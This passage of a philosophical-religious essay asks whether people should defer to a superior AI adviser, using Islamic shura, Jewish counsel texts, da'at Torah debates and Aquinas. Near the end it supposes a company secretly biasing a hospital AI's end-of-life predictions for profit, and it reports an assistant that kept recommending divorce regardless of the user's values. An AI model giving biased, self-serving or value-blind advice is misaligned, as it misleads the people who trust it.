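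Al-Raysuni also relies on two texts that are weaker than he suggests. In the first, a hadith, the Prophet defines prudence as consulting someone and then acting on that person's advice. This would support step 5 (that weighing a known superior's advice means following it when one disagrees) almost word for word. But it comes from Abu Dawud's *al-Marasil*, a collection of reports whose chains of transmission generally lack the link back to the Prophet. In the second, from the Qur'an, the Queen of Sheba tells her nobles that she never makes a weighty decision unless they are present. Al-Raysuni takes this to mean that she needed their consent. But the nobles remind her of their strength in war and leave the decision to her, and she sends King Solomon a gift instead of fighting him.

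### Abu Bakr's early decisions

Abu Bakr became caliph, the Prophet's successor as leader, in 632. He seems to have overruled his advisers in at least two of his first decisions. According to Al Islam's *The System of Mushawarat in Jama'at-e-Ahmadiyya*, another Ahmadiyya work, he refused to call off a military expedition under a young commander, Usama, even if he were to be the last person left alive in Medina. When some tribes stopped paying *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, his advisers unanimously urged leniency, but he went to war with the tribes.

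Abu Bakr could say in both cases that the matter was already settled. The Prophet had ordered Usama's expedition. In al-Bukhari's account of the dispute over *zakat*, in *99. The Book of Holding Fast to the Book and the Sunna*, Umar quoted the Prophet as saying that the life and property of anyone who declares that there is no god but God are safe, unless there is a legal right against them. Abu Bakr answered that *zakat* is what is due from property, presumably meaning that the exception covered it. If so, he was applying a ruling, and scholars on both sides of the dispute over whether counsel binds accept that counsel can't override one.

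But Umar had quoted the Prophet too. The two men disagreed about whether the texts settled the question, and Abu Bakr decided that they did. A duty to follow counsel does little to constrain a leader who can also decide which questions are open to counsel.

Other reports show him relying heavily on advice. Monthly Renaissance says that where the Qur'an and the Prophet's example gave no answer, he decided public matters by consulting the leading Companions. Al-Raysuni adds that he told one of his commanders to consult the others and not to oppose what they said. This was an order to a subordinate, so it does not prove that he thought the same rule bound him.

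### Competent leaders and majorities

Qahtan al-Duri, a modern scholar whom al-Raysuni discusses, takes a middle position. He holds that a leader may decide against most of his advisers if he is qualified for *ijtihad*, the reasoning jurists use to reach a ruling where the texts are silent. In al-Duri's view, a leader who isn't qualified, or who has no opinion of his own, should follow the majority.

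Al-Raysuni thinks al-Duri may be relying on an old principle that a qualified scholar should follow his own reasoning rather than simply imitate another scholar. An ordinary believer, however, should seek out the most knowledgeable scholar of his time and country and adhere to that scholar's judgment, according to the twelfth-century judge Ibn al-Arabi. This is deference, and it seems to support step 5 for people who lack the relevant knowledge. But the believer is asking what his religion requires, and the scholar answers with a legal opinion. It is much less clear that the believer should defer in the same way to advice about an operation or a job.

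Al-Raysuni rejects al-Duri's view for public decisions. He argues that a learned leader may keep believing he is right and try to persuade others, but may not turn his opinion into law against the majority. He concludes that the majority view binds councils that have the power to decide, though it never bound the Prophet. He concedes that neither the Qur'an nor accounts of the Prophet's life state this rule explicitly. Kutty, a scholar at the Islamic Institute of Toronto, is harsher, saying that a leader who abandons the outcome of shura for his own whims has betrayed the community's trust.

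Al-Raysuni sides with majorities mainly because he thinks that they are more likely to be right and that a shared matter belongs to everyone who shares it. With human councils, both reasons usually favour the majority. If an AI were right more often than the council, the first reason would favour the AI, but the second would still favour the council.

Binding counsel also differs from deference as defined earlier, because a leader who obeys a council's vote gives up his power to act alone but can still think the council is wrong. The modern case for binding counsel therefore gives little support to step 5, which is about whose judgment to trust.

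### Advisers and partners

So far "shura" has meant either a leader asking advisers and then deciding, or people who share a matter deciding it together as partners. Rahman thinks only the second deserves the name. He calls it a terrible misconception that shura means a ruler consulting people he considers wise and then choosing whether to accept their advice. He reads the affair in 42:38 as belonging to the whole community, because the verse calls it "their" affair, and he takes "among themselves" to mean that they advise each other as equals. He concludes that the head of the community cannot simply reject the result.

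Rahman's essay doesn't discuss 3:159, the verse that best fits the arrangement he rejects. Muslims probably have both kinds of shura, and Rahman has described one of them well. The Prophet's practice included both. During the siege of Medina in the battle of the Trench, he negotiated a deal to buy off one tribe with a third of the city's date harvest, but he put it to Medina's leading men before completing it. They asked whether it was a command from God or his own idea. When they learned that it was his own, they refused, and one of them struck out the text. The dates were theirs, so he needed their agreement as well as their opinion.

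The same idea appears in a report about the choice of Abu Bakr as caliph. In Hadith Unlocked's *nasai kubra:7081*, the Muslims who had come from Mecca decide to go to those of Medina because "they have a share in this matter".

An AI could in principle be an adviser. Al-Raysuni notes that even Solomon listened to a hoopoe, and he wants councils to refer specialised questions to people with the relevant knowledge. It is less clear whether an AI could be a partner, because Al-Raysuni bases the duty to consult in shared affairs on a shared concern, a shared right, and shared benefit or harm. If a town votes to close its school, as an AI recommended, the parents have to drive their children further every morning, and the AI doesn't share that burden. The AI's manufacturer may have an interest in the decision, but that interest gives the town a reason to be careful and doesn't make the company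 a member of the community.

Greater intelligence wouldn't change this. Rahman says the Qur'an gives no hint of an elite entitled to direct the community "in the name of superior knowledge, understanding or wisdom". He was writing about religious scholars and rulers, but his reason applies at least as well to a machine. If an AI had interests of its own, people might have to consider them, but the AI still wouldn't belong to the community of believers that 42:38 describes.

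Partners can hand a decision to someone else, as the choice of the third caliph shows. In the earliest accounts, which Crone summarises, the dying Umar named a small group of men, usually six, and told them to choose the next caliph from among themselves. When they couldn't agree, Abd al-Rahman ibn Awf offered to withdraw if the others would let him choose. He consulted the candidates and the leading men of Medina and chose Uthman. Crone warns that we can't know what happened, but generations of Muslims accepted the story as an example of shura. It comes close to delegation, since the others agreed in advance to let him choose. But they did so for one occasion only, and they chose one of their own members, who would have to live under whichever caliph he picked.

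In the daughter's case, her father has the most at stake but can't take part. Her brothers might object to giving a computer a voice in a family decision, and she could answer that the voice is meant to be his. After the battle of Hunayn, when the Prophet wanted the fighters' consent to releasing some captives, he sent them away until their leaders could report what they had decided. Like those leaders, the hospital system reports someone else's view and has no stake of its own. But the leaders had spoken to their people, while the system has only estimated what the father would say, so its prediction is evidence about an absent partner's wishes. If, while he was well, he had chosen the system to speak for him, it would be closer to a representative.

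### What else consultation is for

Al-Raysuni lists ten purposes of consultation and complains that most writers mention only the first, which is to find the right course of action or the better of two good ones. An AI with a good record could clearly help with that. It could also help keep the decision-maker's selfishness and strong feelings out of the decision, which is another of the purposes. The daughter can't bear the thought of her father giving up, but her feelings don't affect the system's prediction. Asking for advice is also supposed to teach humility. An AI may be less useful for this, since it is easier to admit ignorance to a computer in private than to a younger brother.

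The other purposes depend on other people taking part. A ruler who has to listen to objections is less likely to become a tyrant, and people whose rights are at stake get their due. Consultation encourages people to speak freely and offer ideas without being asked. It also teaches them to reason, and in al-Raysuni's account the Prophet sometimes consulted his Companions for this purpose about things that may already have been clear to him. People who help make a decision support it more willingly, feel less ill will towards each other over it, and are readier to share the blame if it goes wrong. If the daughter refuses the tube and her father dies within a fortnight, her brothers will probably take it better if they argued the decision through with her than if they heard about it by phone.

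Al-Jassas argued that consultation brings these benefits only if the advice might affect the decision. Some early scholars had said that God told the Prophet to consult his Companions only to please them and raise their standing. Al-Jassas replied that if the Companions had worked hard to reach an opinion and knew that nobody would act on it, they would have felt discouraged instead. Al-Raysuni accepts that pleasing people is one purpose of consultation, but he agrees that the main one is to find the right course and carry it out.

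This is a problem for step 6, the duty to defer to a superior adviser. If the daughter has already decided to do whatever the system predicts, she can still ask her brothers what they think, but their answers can't change her decision, and they will probably notice that. Someone who always defers to one adviser has nothing left to consult anyone else about, except perhaps how to carry out the advice.

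The wish to replace counsellors with something more convenient also predates computers. The jurist al-Tartushi (d. 1126) wrote in the introduction to his *Lamp of Kings* that a king who studied the book could do without his ministers' advice. Such a king could presumably learn a good deal from it, but he would no longer hear his ministers' objections. Al-Raysuni cites al-Tartushi's claim as a sign of how far consultation had declined by then.

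### Praying for guidance

Muslims often pair consultation with *istikhara*, a prayer for God's guidance about a decision. Al-Raysuni quotes a traditional saying that people who pray for guidance will not be disappointed and people who seek advice will not have regrets. Kutty attributes a version of this saying to the Prophet.

The worshipper performs two units of voluntary prayer and then recites a set request. He says that God knows and he does not, and asks God to bring the matter about if it is good for his religion, his livelihood and his final end, and otherwise to turn it away from him and give him something better. Some people wait for a dream or a strong feeling afterwards, but the prayer's wording includes no promise of one. The worshipper still has to find out what he can, ask people who might know, and choose.

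In one way *istikhara* goes further than deferring to an adviser, because the worshipper accepts in advance whatever God brings about, without knowing the reasons. But God doesn't state a conclusion for him to adopt in place of his own, so the prayer can't replace advice. Verse 3:159 similarly separates counsel from trust, since the Prophet asks his followers for counsel, makes a decision, and then places his trust in God.

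## Seeking counsel in Jewish sources

Unlike the Qur'an, which commands the Prophet to consult others, the Torah has no command to seek counsel on ordinary decisions, although Moses takes advice from his father-in-law, Jethro. The Hebrew Bible's best-known lines about *etzah* (counsel) come from Proverbs, a book of sayings that Jewish tradition credits mainly to King Solomon.

### Proverbs on taking advice

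In the English Standard Version's *Proverbs 12:15*, fools are sure that they are doing the right thing, whereas "a wise man listens to advice". The verse describes two kinds of people but gives no command. According to tips.translation.bible's *Translation commentary on Proverbs 12:15*, the second half of the Hebrew literally means "one listening to counsel [is] wise", so listening is how you recognise a wise person. Similarly, according to Proverbs 13:10, insolence leads to quarrels and people who take advice are wise.

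Proverbs 19:20 uses the imperative, "Listen to advice and accept instruction", but it also gives a reason, that the listener will become wise in time. A few verses later, the speaker warns "my son" that he will stray if he stops listening, as a parent or teacher would. Jewish tradition counts 613 commandments, all from the Five Books of Moses, and a line in Proverbs can't add to them. The verse is probably best read as advice, though serious advice, because in Proverbs fools are usually to blame for their foolishness.

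The Hebrew verb for listening, *shama*, can mean anything from hearing to obeying. *Orchot Tzadikim*, a medieval book on ethics excerpted in hebrewbible.app's *Musar על משלי יב:טו*, says that Solomon didn't mean listening with the ears alone. If so, the verses mean that people should heed advice, not just seek it. They can hardly mean that people should follow all of it, since Proverbs 14:15 says that a simple person believes everything while a prudent one watches his step. And if the purpose of listening is to become wise, someone who only carries out other people's conclusions seems to miss that purpose.

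### Rehoboam's advisers

In 1 Kings 12, Solomon's son Rehoboam handles advice badly. He goes to Shechem to become king, and the northern tribes ask him to lighten the heavy burdens his father put on them. He asks for three days to decide. The elders who served Solomon tell him that if he serves the people now and answers them kindly, they will serve him forever. He then asks the young men he grew up with, who suggest telling the people that where his father used whips, he will use scorpions. Rehoboam follows the young men's advice. Ten of the twelve tribes break away and stone the official he sends to them, and Rehoboam escapes to Jerusalem.

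Rehoboam took time to consult both groups, but his fault lay in how he chose between their advice. Another ethical text that hebrewbible.app excerpts lists him with Korah, who led a revolt against Moses, among men who "cared only for their own opinion". Although he did what his friends suggested, the chapter says that he abandoned the elders' advice before he turned to them. He also asked the elders how they would answer the people, but asked his friends what "we" should answer. He had probably already made up his mind and wanted others to agree. Similarly, if the daughter dislikes what the nurse says about the feeding tube and rings the one cousin who always agrees with her, she isn't heeding either of them.

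The story gives only weak support to step 5 of the argument from seeking counsel, that weighing a known superior's advice means following it when one disagrees. The elders had more experience, and disaster followed when Rehoboam overruled them, but their record was mixed, since they had served Solomon, whose demands the people were complaining about. Rehoboam had a better reason to take their advice, and he could have seen it for himself. The people had told him what they wanted, and only the elders' advice addressed it. The narrator also says that God brought about Rehoboam's refusal in order to fulfil a prophecy, which makes the chapter an awkward source of lessons in decision-making. Later in the same chapter Jeroboam, the new northern king, also takes counsel, and then sets up two golden calves for his people to worship.

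### Learning from everyone

Avot, a short collection of ethical teachings in the Mishnah (the text from around the year 200 on which the Talmud comments), includes several rabbinic sayings about learning from others. In Avot 4:1, Ben Zoma says that a wise person is one who learns from everyone. He cites a line in Psalm 119, which he takes to mean that the psalmist gained understanding *from* all his teachers, though many translators render it as a boast that he understands *more than* all of them. Learning from everyone includes learning from people who know less, so by Ben Zoma's standard a teacher needn't have superior insight. He is speaking of human beings, but in Proverbs 6:6 the lazy person is told to study the ant, so a teacher apparently needn't be human, although observing an ant is different from asking for advice.

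In Avot 2:7, Hillel, a sage of the first century BCE, says, among other pairings, that more property brings more worry and more counsel brings more understanding. Like Proverbs 12:15, this is an observation. The benefit he names is understanding rather than a correct decision, and someone who accepts the right answer without grasping the reasons may not gain it.

Avot 1:6 instructs people to provide themselves with a teacher. Maimonides comments that they should do this even if the teacher isn't really fit to teach them, because people learn better with someone else than alone. On this view, a teacher can be useful without being wiser than the pupil. Avot 1:16 repeats the instruction and adds that it will remove doubt, but Maimonides thinks that line is about *p'sak*, a ruling on religious law. The talk from Yeshivat Har Etzion says the teacher's role centres on law, Torah and the service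 of God, with some general guidance. It adds that rabbis must educate students to decide important matters for themselves.

### Physicians of the soul

Maimonides comes closer than any of these sayings do to stating a duty of moral docility, a duty to let someone else correct one's character. In the passage translated in Sefaria's *Concerning the Diseases of the Soul*, he compares the soul to the body. Sick people may find sweet things bitter and crave dust or coal, so a doctor forbids what they want and prescribes things they find disgusting until they are well enough to choose good food again. People with a diseased soul likewise think that bad is good, so they should consult the sages, who are "the moral physicians". Maimonides repeats this instruction in his law code, in Hilkhot De'ot 2:1, which gives it more weight than a proverb has on its own. There he applies the verse in Proverbs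 about fools who despise wisdom to people who won't go to the sages.

Maimonides also reads Proverbs 12:15 in this light. The fool doesn't know that his soul is ill, and the counsel that makes a person wise comes from a sage, who shows him the way that is actually right. This comes close to requiring deference. A man with a violent temper thinks his outbursts are justified, so if he tests the sage's advice against his own sense of justice, he will reject it. Maimonides prescribes that such a man train himself not to react, even when someone hits or curses him, until the temper has gone. By then he should be able to tell good from bad for himself again, like the cured patient who chooses good food, and so no longer need to defer to the sage.

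This does not extend well to a superior adviser, because someone whose judgment is merely worse than the system's is unlike the patient. The patient's taste misleads him, making bitter things seem sweet. A person who is less accurate than an AI still knows some things that can count as evidence. The daughter may be worse than the hospital system at predicting her father's wishes, but nothing is wrong with her memory of what he said about the neighbour's tube. Maimonides' remedy also depends on patients noticing that they are ill. He says that those who don't notice, or who notice and carry on as before, will end like a sick man who refuses treatment and dies.

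Maimonides didn't assume that everyone would have a sage nearby. Sefaria's *Hilkhot De'ot Chapter 2:1-2* includes his comment on a saying in Avot about striving to be a man where there are no men. He writes that if there are no wise people to teach you, you should teach yourself.

### The claim of da'at Torah

Maimonides' sages treat people's characters. In modern times, Orthodox Jews have argued over whether great Torah scholars should also guide them on matters such as careers, elections and war. The claim that they should is called *da'at Torah*, "Torah view". Katz (1994), in *Conceived in Iniquity*, points out that the phrase occurs only once in the Babylonian Talmud, where it contrasts with a scholar's personal opinion. In its modern sense, it means a pronouncement that binds religious Jews because of the general prestige of the scholars who make it. According to *Emunat Hahamim, Da’at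 Torah, and National Security*, Haredi (often called ultra-Orthodox) Jews take the idea for granted and Modern Orthodox Jews don't accept it, though some Modern Orthodox rabbis accept a mild version.

The essay *Emunat Hakhamim* opposes this kind of deference to the sages but quotes some of the strongest statements in its favor. Eliyahu Dessler, an influential 20th-century Haredi teacher, wrote that when the sages seem plainly mistaken, "my seeing is null and void" compared with their clear minds and the help they receive from God. Bernard Weinberger thought that the greatest scholars have a gift bordering remotely on prophecy and should be "the final and sole arbiters" of communal policy. The essay's author once asked an Israeli chief rabbi whether he would risk the country's security on a rabbinic saying that God protects Jews who study Torah. He said yes, and added that soldiers should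 put down their weapons and study.

Cohen defends a more moderate version. Medieval commentators such as the Ritva held that Torah scholars perceive things that natural intelligence couldn't grasp. Cohen compares such a scholar to a doctor who has run all the tests, found nothing, and still has a strong feeling about what is wrong with the patient. The doctor may be mistaken but is much more likely to be right than the patient. Cohen also tells of a man who asked Elchanan Wasserman, a prominent rabbi, about a business venture. Wasserman studied for a while before answering. When the man asked where in the Talmud he had found the answer, Wasserman said that the words of Torah straighten the mind.

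The story doesn't include what happened to the business. This is the main weakness of the comparison with doctors, whose hunches deserve trust because they have seen the outcomes of many earlier cases. A superior adviser, as defined at the start, has a known record, and the record of famous rabbis in worldly affairs is at best uneven. YUTorah's *Shoftim 5784-2024* (2024) says that perhaps the gravest question for da'at Torah is how great rabbis could have advised Jews not to leave Europe before the Holocaust. Plenty of other people misjudged the danger, so this doesn't show that rabbis were worse advisers than anyone else, but it does count heavily against a gift close to prophecy. Lichtenstein (2024), in *If There Is No “Da’at,” How Can We Have Leadership?*, gives a more ordinary example. He blames religious leaders for encouraging large families while leaving the children without the education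 to earn a living, and describes a man who came to his door collecting money for himself and thirteen siblings.

People who believe in da'at Torah don't always follow it either. During the Gulf War of 1991, according to an article in a Haredi newspaper that Cohen cites, leading rabbis in Israel unanimously urged people in the country to stay, but yeshiva students fled in large numbers.

### What the critics object to

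Some critics dispute the history behind the idea. Lawrence Kaplan, the best-known academic critic, told Pelta in *Interview with Professor Lawrence Kaplan* that it grew out of older ideas about rabbis. He thinks its supporters greatly expanded these because modern life was challenging rabbinic authority. He also doubts a much-quoted saying attributed to the Hafetz Hayyim, a revered rabbi who died in 1933, that someone with a pure Torah view can solve all worldly problems. The saying rests on another rabbi's memory of a conversation, and Kaplan says the Hafetz Hayyim's own writings don't go as far. Kaplan finds the idea hard to criticise because it is a "moving target", which its defenders often describe modestly when answering critics. He wouldn't necessarily disagree much with the modest version, but he finds that in practice people use the idea to silence dissent.

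The Modern Orthodox objection to infallibility does not apply to the modest version, because an adviser can be fallible and still worth following, as Cohen's doctor is. Shafran, in *What Da’at Torah Really Means*, quotes the objection from Norman Lamm, the long-time president of Yeshiva University. "There is no principle of infallibility that we accept", Lamm said, explaining why the university gave no great weight to its leading Talmudists' opinions about who should succeed him.

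Blau has two better objections. One is that the rabbis often don't know enough. In 1912 a German Jew asked Hayyim Ozer Grodzinski, the great rabbi of Vilna, whether Orthodox Jews should break away from the wider Jewish community in Germany. Grodzinski replied that Talmudic sources couldn't answer this and that it needed a sage who lived there and knew the people. Blau argues that even a long letter with all the facts couldn't pass on years of experience to a distant rabbi. The daughter has the same problem if she has to type a summary of her father into the hospital system. She may leave out what matters most because it has never occurred to her that anyone wouldn't know it.

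Blau's other objection would apply even to an adviser who knew everything relevant. For some choices, he writes, we want "not the most informed decision but the particular individual's decision". He cites Joseph Colon, a fifteenth-century Italian rabbi, who ruled that a child may disobey parents who object to the person he wants to marry. Part of Colon's reasoning was that Judaism wants husbands and wives to love each other, and Blau adds that nobody else can tell a person whom he will love. Yitzchak Hutner, an otherwise rather authoritarian rabbi, told a man who wrote to him for advice that he couldn't give any, because the decision was a matter of will and not of intellect. This objection would protect the father's own choice about a feeding tube if he could still make it, but it protects the daughter's opinion much less, because her task is to find out what he would have chosen.

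Both sides cite Joseph B. Soloveitchik, the leading Modern Orthodox rabbi in twentieth-century America. According to Cohen, he taught that a Jew must subjugate his will to his religious teacher, hard as that is. Yet Blau quotes him as saying of moral questions that would shape a person's future, "I never give a yes or no answer". He would explain the options and leave the choice to the student. The two accounts are compatible if the first is about what the Torah teaches and the second is about choices it leaves open. Shafran reports that another rabbi who knew Soloveitchik had a similar impression, that Soloveitchik considered his views binding on religious law but not on politics.

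Lichtenstein accepts *da'at Torah* in principle, but asks whose view counts as *da'at Torah*. When Hutner's wife died, a learned visitor told him that her death was a good thing because she was now in the world of truth. Hutner was furious, and quoted a rabbinic saying that a scholar without *da'at* is worse than a rotting carcass. Lichtenstein takes *da'at* here to mean common sense and an understanding of the person and the situation. He sees no reason to rely on a scholar who lacks it, however learned.

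### Shneur Zalman's letter

A striking Jewish text against taking worldly questions to a sage is a letter by Shneur Zalman of Liadi (1745–1812), whose own followers wanted to ask him such questions. He founded the Lubavitch branch of Hasidism, a movement in which people often travelled long distances to consult their leader, the rebbe. The letter is the twenty-second in Iggeret HaKodesh, a part of his book the *Tanya*. The printed version omits the opening, in which, according to Israel National News, he set fixed hours for private audiences and protested that requests for worldly advice were interfering with his other work. Besides this complaint about his workload, the letter gives an argument against seeking such advice from a sage.

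His argument starts from the point quoted in the Har Etzion talk, that Jews of old took worldly questions only to prophets. In the *Lessons in Tanya* translation, he explains that only prophecy reveals the answers, so even the greatest sages of the Talmud could not supply them. He cites a Talmudic list of seven hidden things, which includes both how a person will earn a living and when the kingdom of David will return, and infers that a sage knows no more about the first than about the second. Avot 6:1 is a difficulty for him because it says that people benefit from the counsel of someone who studies Torah for its own sake. He answers that this means counsel about the Torah, such as when to add a leap month. Cohen notes that the Meiri, a commentator in medieval Provence, took the same line to include advice on material affairs. The wording of the saying allows either reading.

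According to the commentary in the Steinsaltz Center's *Igeret Hakodesh, Epistle 22*, Shneur Zalman had nothing against asking a friend or an expert for advice. He objected to his followers wanting a prophet's certainty from their rebbe and expecting him to take responsibility for their lives, as a father does for small children. In worldly matters, the commentary says, a sage "has no such advantage." This part of the letter fits step 2 of the argument from seeking counsel, the claim that an adviser earns attention through better insight. A follower worried about the price of cattle should ask someone who understands cattle. By the same reasoning, he could ask an AI with a good record on cattle prices, as long as he didn't treat it as a prophet.

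The letter then gives a reason that doesn't depend on what a sage knows. Shneur Zalman says that his followers find suffering so unbearable that they travel from town to town for advice. He says they should instead examine their conduct and turn back to God, as a wise son faces a loving father's punishment rather than running away. The Steinsaltz Center adds that people must still do what they can to earn a living and heal themselves. Better advice wouldn't remove this objection, and might make the problem worse by giving people more reason to keep asking. The daughter could check the system's prediction every hour to avoid sitting with her father, and a more accurate prediction wouldn't help. Blau suspects that the followers also preferred business questions because the answers to spiritual ones might have demanded more of them.

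### Foolish or forbidden

Lichtenstein describes a position between the two sides, held by Aharon Feldman, a Haredi leader in Baltimore. Feldman says that Jews have no legal obligation to follow great rabbis in worldly matters, but that anyone who believes God has given these rabbis special insight would be foolish not to ask them. People with a serious illness look for the greatest expert, and he thinks they should do the same with their other problems. This is close to the first four steps of the argument from seeking counsel, with a rabbi in place of the AI. If the adviser really does see better, the conclusion is reasonable for either a rabbi or an AI, but it concerns good sense rather than duty. In Proverbs, admittedly, being foolish is closer to doing wrong than it is in modern English.

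A duty to defer needs more support than this. Pelta argued for it to Kaplan by describing a Haredi Jew who wants to play safe. If the man follows his own judgment he may go wrong, but if he does whatever Rav Elyashiv (a revered Haredi authority) says, he will follow the rabbi into heaven. Kaplan replied that God might prefer people who think. The man should respect and study the rabbi's view, Kaplan added, but has no reason to assume that God wants him to accept it uncritically, especially when other rabbis disagree. The point about disagreement would be weaker for an adviser with no serious rivals. Nachum Rabinovitch, whom *Emunat Hakhamim* quotes, similarly distinguishes a person who asks for advice and then acts on his own responsibility from one who leans on a "great tree" without thinking. He calls such unthinking reliance childish and a perversion of faith in the sages.

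Expecting people to defer can also stop them from asking for advice. When Blau was finishing high school, his study partner couldn't decide whether to spend the next year in Israel or stay in New York. He wouldn't discuss it with the head of their yeshiva, because then he would have had to do what the man said. As a result, he missed any useful advice he might have heard.

These texts support a duty to seek and heed advice, at least when a decision is serious or one's own judgment is unreliable. An adviser's superior wisdom doesn't create that duty by itself. Maimonides sends only the sick to the sage, though the sage is just as wise when his neighbours are healthy. The daughter would do well to consult a superior AI because her decision is hard and she isn't sure what her father would have wanted. Someone with an easier choice could decide without consulting it and not be a fool.

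## Whether an AI has the qualities of a good adviser

According to step 2 of the argument from seeking counsel, an adviser earns attention by having better insight. Many of the writers discussed so far would add that an adviser must be honest and want what is good for the person asking. They had human advisers in mind, some of whom used their extensive knowledge against the people who trusted them.

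### Knowledge, integrity and experience

Ibn al-Azraq, a fifteenth-century jurist from Muslim Spain, listed twelve conditions for an adviser. He should have a sound mind and long experience, be pious, wish the asker well, think calmly, have no bias in the matter, and have both knowledge of the subject and practice in it. He should also be the asker's social equal, keep secrets, envy nobody, and not fear that his advice will hurt him or someone he loves. If he fails to give the advice requested, he should explain why. He should be neither too jolly nor too gloomy.

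Al-Raysuni finds some of this excessive. He rejects the condition about rank because the Prophet consulted people far below him. He reduces the list to knowledge, integrity and experience. Experience means knowing how things go in practice. Integrity covers goodwill, freedom from bias and the ability to keep a confidence. He warns that without integrity, a person's knowledge may do others more harm than good. His example is Satan, who swore to Adam and his wife that he wished them well while talking them into eating from the forbidden tree. Al-Raysuni also quotes a hadith in which the Prophet describes advisers as "entrusted with other people's confidence".

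Al-Raysuni lets a council combine scholars who have little practical experience with practical people who have read little, but he makes no similar allowance for members who lack integrity. By that standard, an honest AI with wide knowledge and no experience might be useful alongside other advisers. His summary has no obvious place for one of the twelve conditions, that an adviser who can't help should explain why. This condition matters for an AI because it can produce a fluent answer to almost anything.

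Jewish law forbids giving bad advice. Leviticus 19:14 prohibits putting a stumbling block before the blind, and the Sifra, an early rabbinic commentary, takes "blind" to include people who can't see their way in some matter. No one may give them advice that is wrong for them. One of the Sifra's examples is an adviser who tells a man to sell his field and buy a donkey because the adviser wants the field. Such an adviser can always claim that he meant well, and only he and God know whether he did. The Sifra connects this with the end of the verse, "you shall fear your God". In the Talmud (Sanhedrin 76b), Rabbi Akiva warns the person asking to beware of anyone whose advice serves his own ends.

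Some people trust machines because they expect them to have no ulterior motives. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment with 302 participants, who were more willing to let an AI check that others were complying with moral rules than to let it make moral decisions. Among those considering an AI that checks compliance, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those considering one that makes decisions. However, the company that sells an AI may have ulterior motives even if the AI has none.

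### Ahithophel and Hushai

In 2 Samuel, people value the advice of Ahithophel, King David's counsellor, as highly as an answer from God. When David's son Absalom rebels, Ahithophel joins him. The narrator doesn't say why, though two genealogical notes suggest that Ahithophel was the grandfather of Bathsheba, whose husband David had sent to his death. Ahithophel first tells Absalom to sleep with his father's concubines, to show the rebels that father and son can never make peace. Absalom does so in a tent on the palace roof. Ahithophel then asks for 12,000 men to chase David that night, while he is tired, and kill only David.

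The narrator calls the second plan good counsel, and it would probably have worked. Aquinas couldn't have called it good deliberation, because the goal was evil. Yet Ahithophel fits the definition of a superior adviser used so far, which requires only a known record of being right. He had presumably earned most of that record while loyal to David. David could learn from it how good Ahithophel's advice was, but not that he would later advise someone else.

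Absalom asks for a second opinion from Hushai, who is secretly still working for David. Hushai says that Ahithophel is wrong this time and that Absalom should wait, gather the whole nation and lead it into battle himself. Absalom prefers this plan. The delay lets David escape across the Jordan, and Absalom later loses the war and is killed. The narrator says that God arranged for Absalom to reject the good advice, but Hushai helped by offering him a bigger army and personal command of it. When Ahithophel sees that Absalom has ignored him, he goes home, puts his affairs in order and hangs himself.

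Absalom's mistake was mainly about whom Hushai worked for. The daughter could make a similar mistake if the company behind the hospital's system also owned nursing homes, which earn money for as long as a patient with a feeding tube lives. The company could bias the predictions slightly towards tubes, and no single family would notice. Researchers who compared enough predictions with patients' own answers would probably detect the bias, unless the company changed the system after the test.

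### Conscience and hidden values

In the encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) gives several reasons for not treating AI as wise. He grants that it often surpasses people in speed and calculation, but writes that it has no body or experiences and doesn't know "from within" what love, work or friendship mean. He says it has no conscience because it doesn't judge good and evil or bear responsibility for the consequences. He describes its learning as statistical adaptation without "inner growth", whereas a person learns by being changed over the years by choices, mistakes and forgiveness.

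An AI's lack of experience is as weak an objection to consulting it as it was to extending docility to a machine. The objection about responsibility is stronger. A nurse who gave careless advice would have to face the family and might lose sleep or her job, while the system would face none of these consequences. If advisers are trustees, the daughter needs a person or institution that will answer for what the system tells her.

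Leo XIV also writes that even the designers of these systems have only a limited understanding of how they work, because developers "cultivate" them more than they build them. This is hard to reconcile with his confidence that the systems understand nothing of what they produce. He presumably bases that confidence on a view about what kinds of beings can understand anything, since on his own account nobody could have learned this by looking inside the systems.

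His warning about hidden values doesn't depend on that view. He says the answers seem objective but reflect the cultural assumptions of the people who designed and trained the system. George Mikros, a professor at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, gives an example from a widely shared video by a Kuwaiti expert on education and society. An AI assistant presented with complicated marital problems repeatedly recommended divorce, and barely changed its advice when given arguments from Islamic teaching. Mikros suspects that the training text favoured individualism over duties to family and community, and that developers, wary of liability, had tuned the system to recommend leaving a troubled situation rather than enduring it.

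One video is weak evidence, and divorce may have been the right answer in some of those cases. But unlike a wife who asks her imam, a chatbot's user usually doesn't know even roughly which tradition the advice comes from. Leo XIV doubts that "alignment", the effort to make AI act on human values, would solve this by itself, because the few people who control AI would choose the values. He wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks and shared standards of justice. As more immediate steps, Mikros suggests that users ask for advice within a named tradition, and that the system show its sources and refer people to human counsellors when the stakes are high. He calls a system that never admits ignorance "unsafe by design", which is close to Ibn al-Azraq's condition about explaining a failure to advise.

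### Thomist objections

*How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (Xu, 2024) examines proposals for an "artificial moral advisor" in light of Aquinas. Some philosophers would let such a program make moral decisions for people, and others would have it recommend actions based on the user's own values. Xu concentrates on a more modest version that questions users as Socrates did, for example by asking whether they have noticed that two of their claims contradict each other.

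Xu argues that even this program can't be virtuous in the way a person can. Virtue belongs to a rational soul, which the program lacks. Virtue is also directed ultimately to God, whereas the program has only the purposes its designers gave it. Finally, Christians receive some virtues directly from God, and no one can measure these by human standards or build them into a mathematical model. In Xu's view, a program can have at most "delegated virtues", which its designers put there.

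These arguments count against the program's advice only if virtuous advice has to come from a virtuous adviser, as Xu assumes. On that assumption, the argument from God-given virtues would rule out too many human advisers. Aquinas relied constantly on Aristotle in ethics, even though Aristotle was a pagan and Aquinas therefore had no reason to credit him with faith or Christian charity. Xu's conclusion is milder than the premise suggests, since it allows that a program with delegated virtues could help people become more virtuous as long as it doesn't decide for them.

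Peirats and Arteaga (2026), in *Verdad, prudencia y mediación técnica*, apply Aquinas's finer distinctions to AI. They credit it with superhuman *synesis*, sound judgment by common rules, because developers train it to find recurring patterns. They deny that it has *eubulia*, good deliberation, because it can plan for a wicked end as efficiently as for a good one. They compare its way of answering to *eustochia*, a knack for quick and lucky guesses, because it answers at once, without patient inquiry.

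Peirats and Arteaga also argue that AI lacks *gnome*, the ability to judge cases in which the common rule would lead to injustice. In Aquinas's example, you should normally return what someone has left with you for safekeeping, but not if he is an enemy of your country. Peirats and Arteaga argue that AI cannot recognize such exceptions because it relies entirely on past data, and they cite the errors systems make on cases unlike their training data.

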